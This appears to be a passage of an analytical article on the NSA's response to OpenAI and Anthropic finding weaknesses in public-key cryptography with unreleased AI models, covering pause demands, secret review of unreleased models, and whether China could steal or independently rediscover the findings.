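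According to *The New York Times*, the NSA wanted Anthropic and OpenAI to confine any further work to small teams in close contact with the agency, rather than stop completely. The agency is also considering whether to require security clearances for the researchers and a right to see findings first. Seeing findings first would resemble the 1981 review, though the AI companies have more reason to comply than professors did, because the government is a customer and can restrict exports of their models. Clearances would be a bigger change, because they would exclude many foreign researchers and make the remaining work look like a classified programme inside a private company.

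### Which companies stopped

According to VandeHei, it is unclear whether all the companies paused. OpenAI and Anthropic did not announce a pause in their 5 December statement. They said that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping develop new attacks.

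The companies also defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They described testing a model's cryptographic skills before release as something they still do, so they may have stopped pursuing the weaknesses they had already found while continuing to test whether new models can find others. Google did not sign the statement, and its position is even less clear.

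A pause of this kind would barely slow the frontier, no matter who observed it. The companies used general models that are good at mathematics to find the weaknesses, and they can keep improving those models without working on cryptography.

### Unreleased models

VandeHei also writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and links it to President Trump's choice of Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force on superintelligence.

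The account gives no names or dates, and it may include models whose restriction was already public, such as the two that Anthropic withdrew in June. It also does not explain how an agency can reject a model when the official review is voluntary. Companies may comply because they know the government could impose export controls again.

If the account is right, the US government already restricts AI selectively, in a mild and secret way, since the NSA can examine models that the public cannot buy. But holding back finished models would not slow the frontier, because the frontier includes unreleased models.

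### Theft or independent discovery

American intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' findings and use them to break encryption, VandeHei reports. The companies guard their own secrets, and China could not steal findings they had never made. Secrecy would also protect old messages. The NSA warned on 2 December that foreign intelligence services already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. No new encryption standard can protect data they have already copied.

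The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award in 2012, opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes closer cooperation with the security agencies and thinks researchers should be careful about how they disclose weaknesses in systems people use, but she doesn't want discovery itself slowed. She argues that cryptography is strong because researchers have spent decades trying to break it in the open, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy researcher formerly at the American Civil Liberties Union, also argues that they cannot be kept in one country. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in the field, though she has also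 worked on its foundations for more than 40 years.

The two sides worry about different ways China could learn of a weakness, theft and independent discovery. A pause at home reduces what a spy can steal, but it doesn't stop a Chinese mathematician or model from finding the same weakness. History supports Goldwasser's view that others will find it, since outsiders independently worked out secrets held by GCHQ, IBM and the NSA. OpenAI and Anthropic have now separately made similar discoveries within months of each other. This is weaker evidence about China, because both companies are American, work at the frontier and probably use similar methods.

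The history gives Goldwasser less support on timing. GCHQ's secret lasted four years and IBM's lasted 16, and in 2026 even a few months could matter. If Chinese models reach the same mathematical ability about seven months after American ones, as their average lag suggests, they could find the weaknesses around the middle of 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of that year. Other organisations will take longer, so they would benefit from a longer delay.

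A secret is also harder to keep once people know it exists. According to *How to Respond* (Knodel, 2026), Anthropic showed its theoretical papers to a few cryptographers in November, and by 26 November *Nature* had published a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough. The rumours were wrong about those papers. But the official warnings of 2 December then showed every capable laboratory that AI could find something important, and the later statement made clear that the weaknesses lay in the mathematics of existing public-key methods. The government could hardly have avoided revealing this, because it had to give people a reason to replace their encryption.

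Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, suspects another motive. Freedom Bunker reports that he expects AI to discover secret weaknesses that the NSA placed in encryption standards. In 2015 the House voted 383 to 43 for his amendment to stop NIST from consulting the NSA or the CIA on altering such standards, but the final bill did not include it. The flawed generator gives his suspicion some basis. But an agency that mainly wanted to keep its access probably would not tell everyone to abandon the vulnerable methods as fast as possible.

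### Whether the NSA or China is continuing the work

The NSA has not said whether it is continuing the paused research itself. It very likely at least studies the findings, since its job is to protect the government's secret communications and read those of other countries. The NSA's *Research Overview* lists "crypto mathematics" first among the agency's five areas of research. *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026) reports that by May the agency was also using Anthropic's Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft software.

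It is less certain whether the NSA could match the companies. They made their discoveries with unreleased models, which the NSA may be able to test but not run for months on its own problems. Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* found in 2025 that many American intelligence agencies preferred to build their own software around commercial chatbots, which often left them far behind the latest public versions. An insider described the NSA as an exception. But if the small teams at Anthropic and OpenAI continue under the NSA's guidance, the agency does not need to match them, and the state would replace nearly everything the pause had stopped.

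There is no public evidence that Chinese groups have taken up the work, but they would have earlier research to build on. In 2004 and 2005 a team under Wang Xiaoyun, then at Shandong University, found and published serious weaknesses in two widely used cryptographic standards, one of them designed by the NSA. A Chinese intelligence service that found the weaknesses of 2026 would have good reason to say nothing, as GCHQ and the NSA did in the 1970s, so the lack of published results is not evidence that nobody in China is looking.
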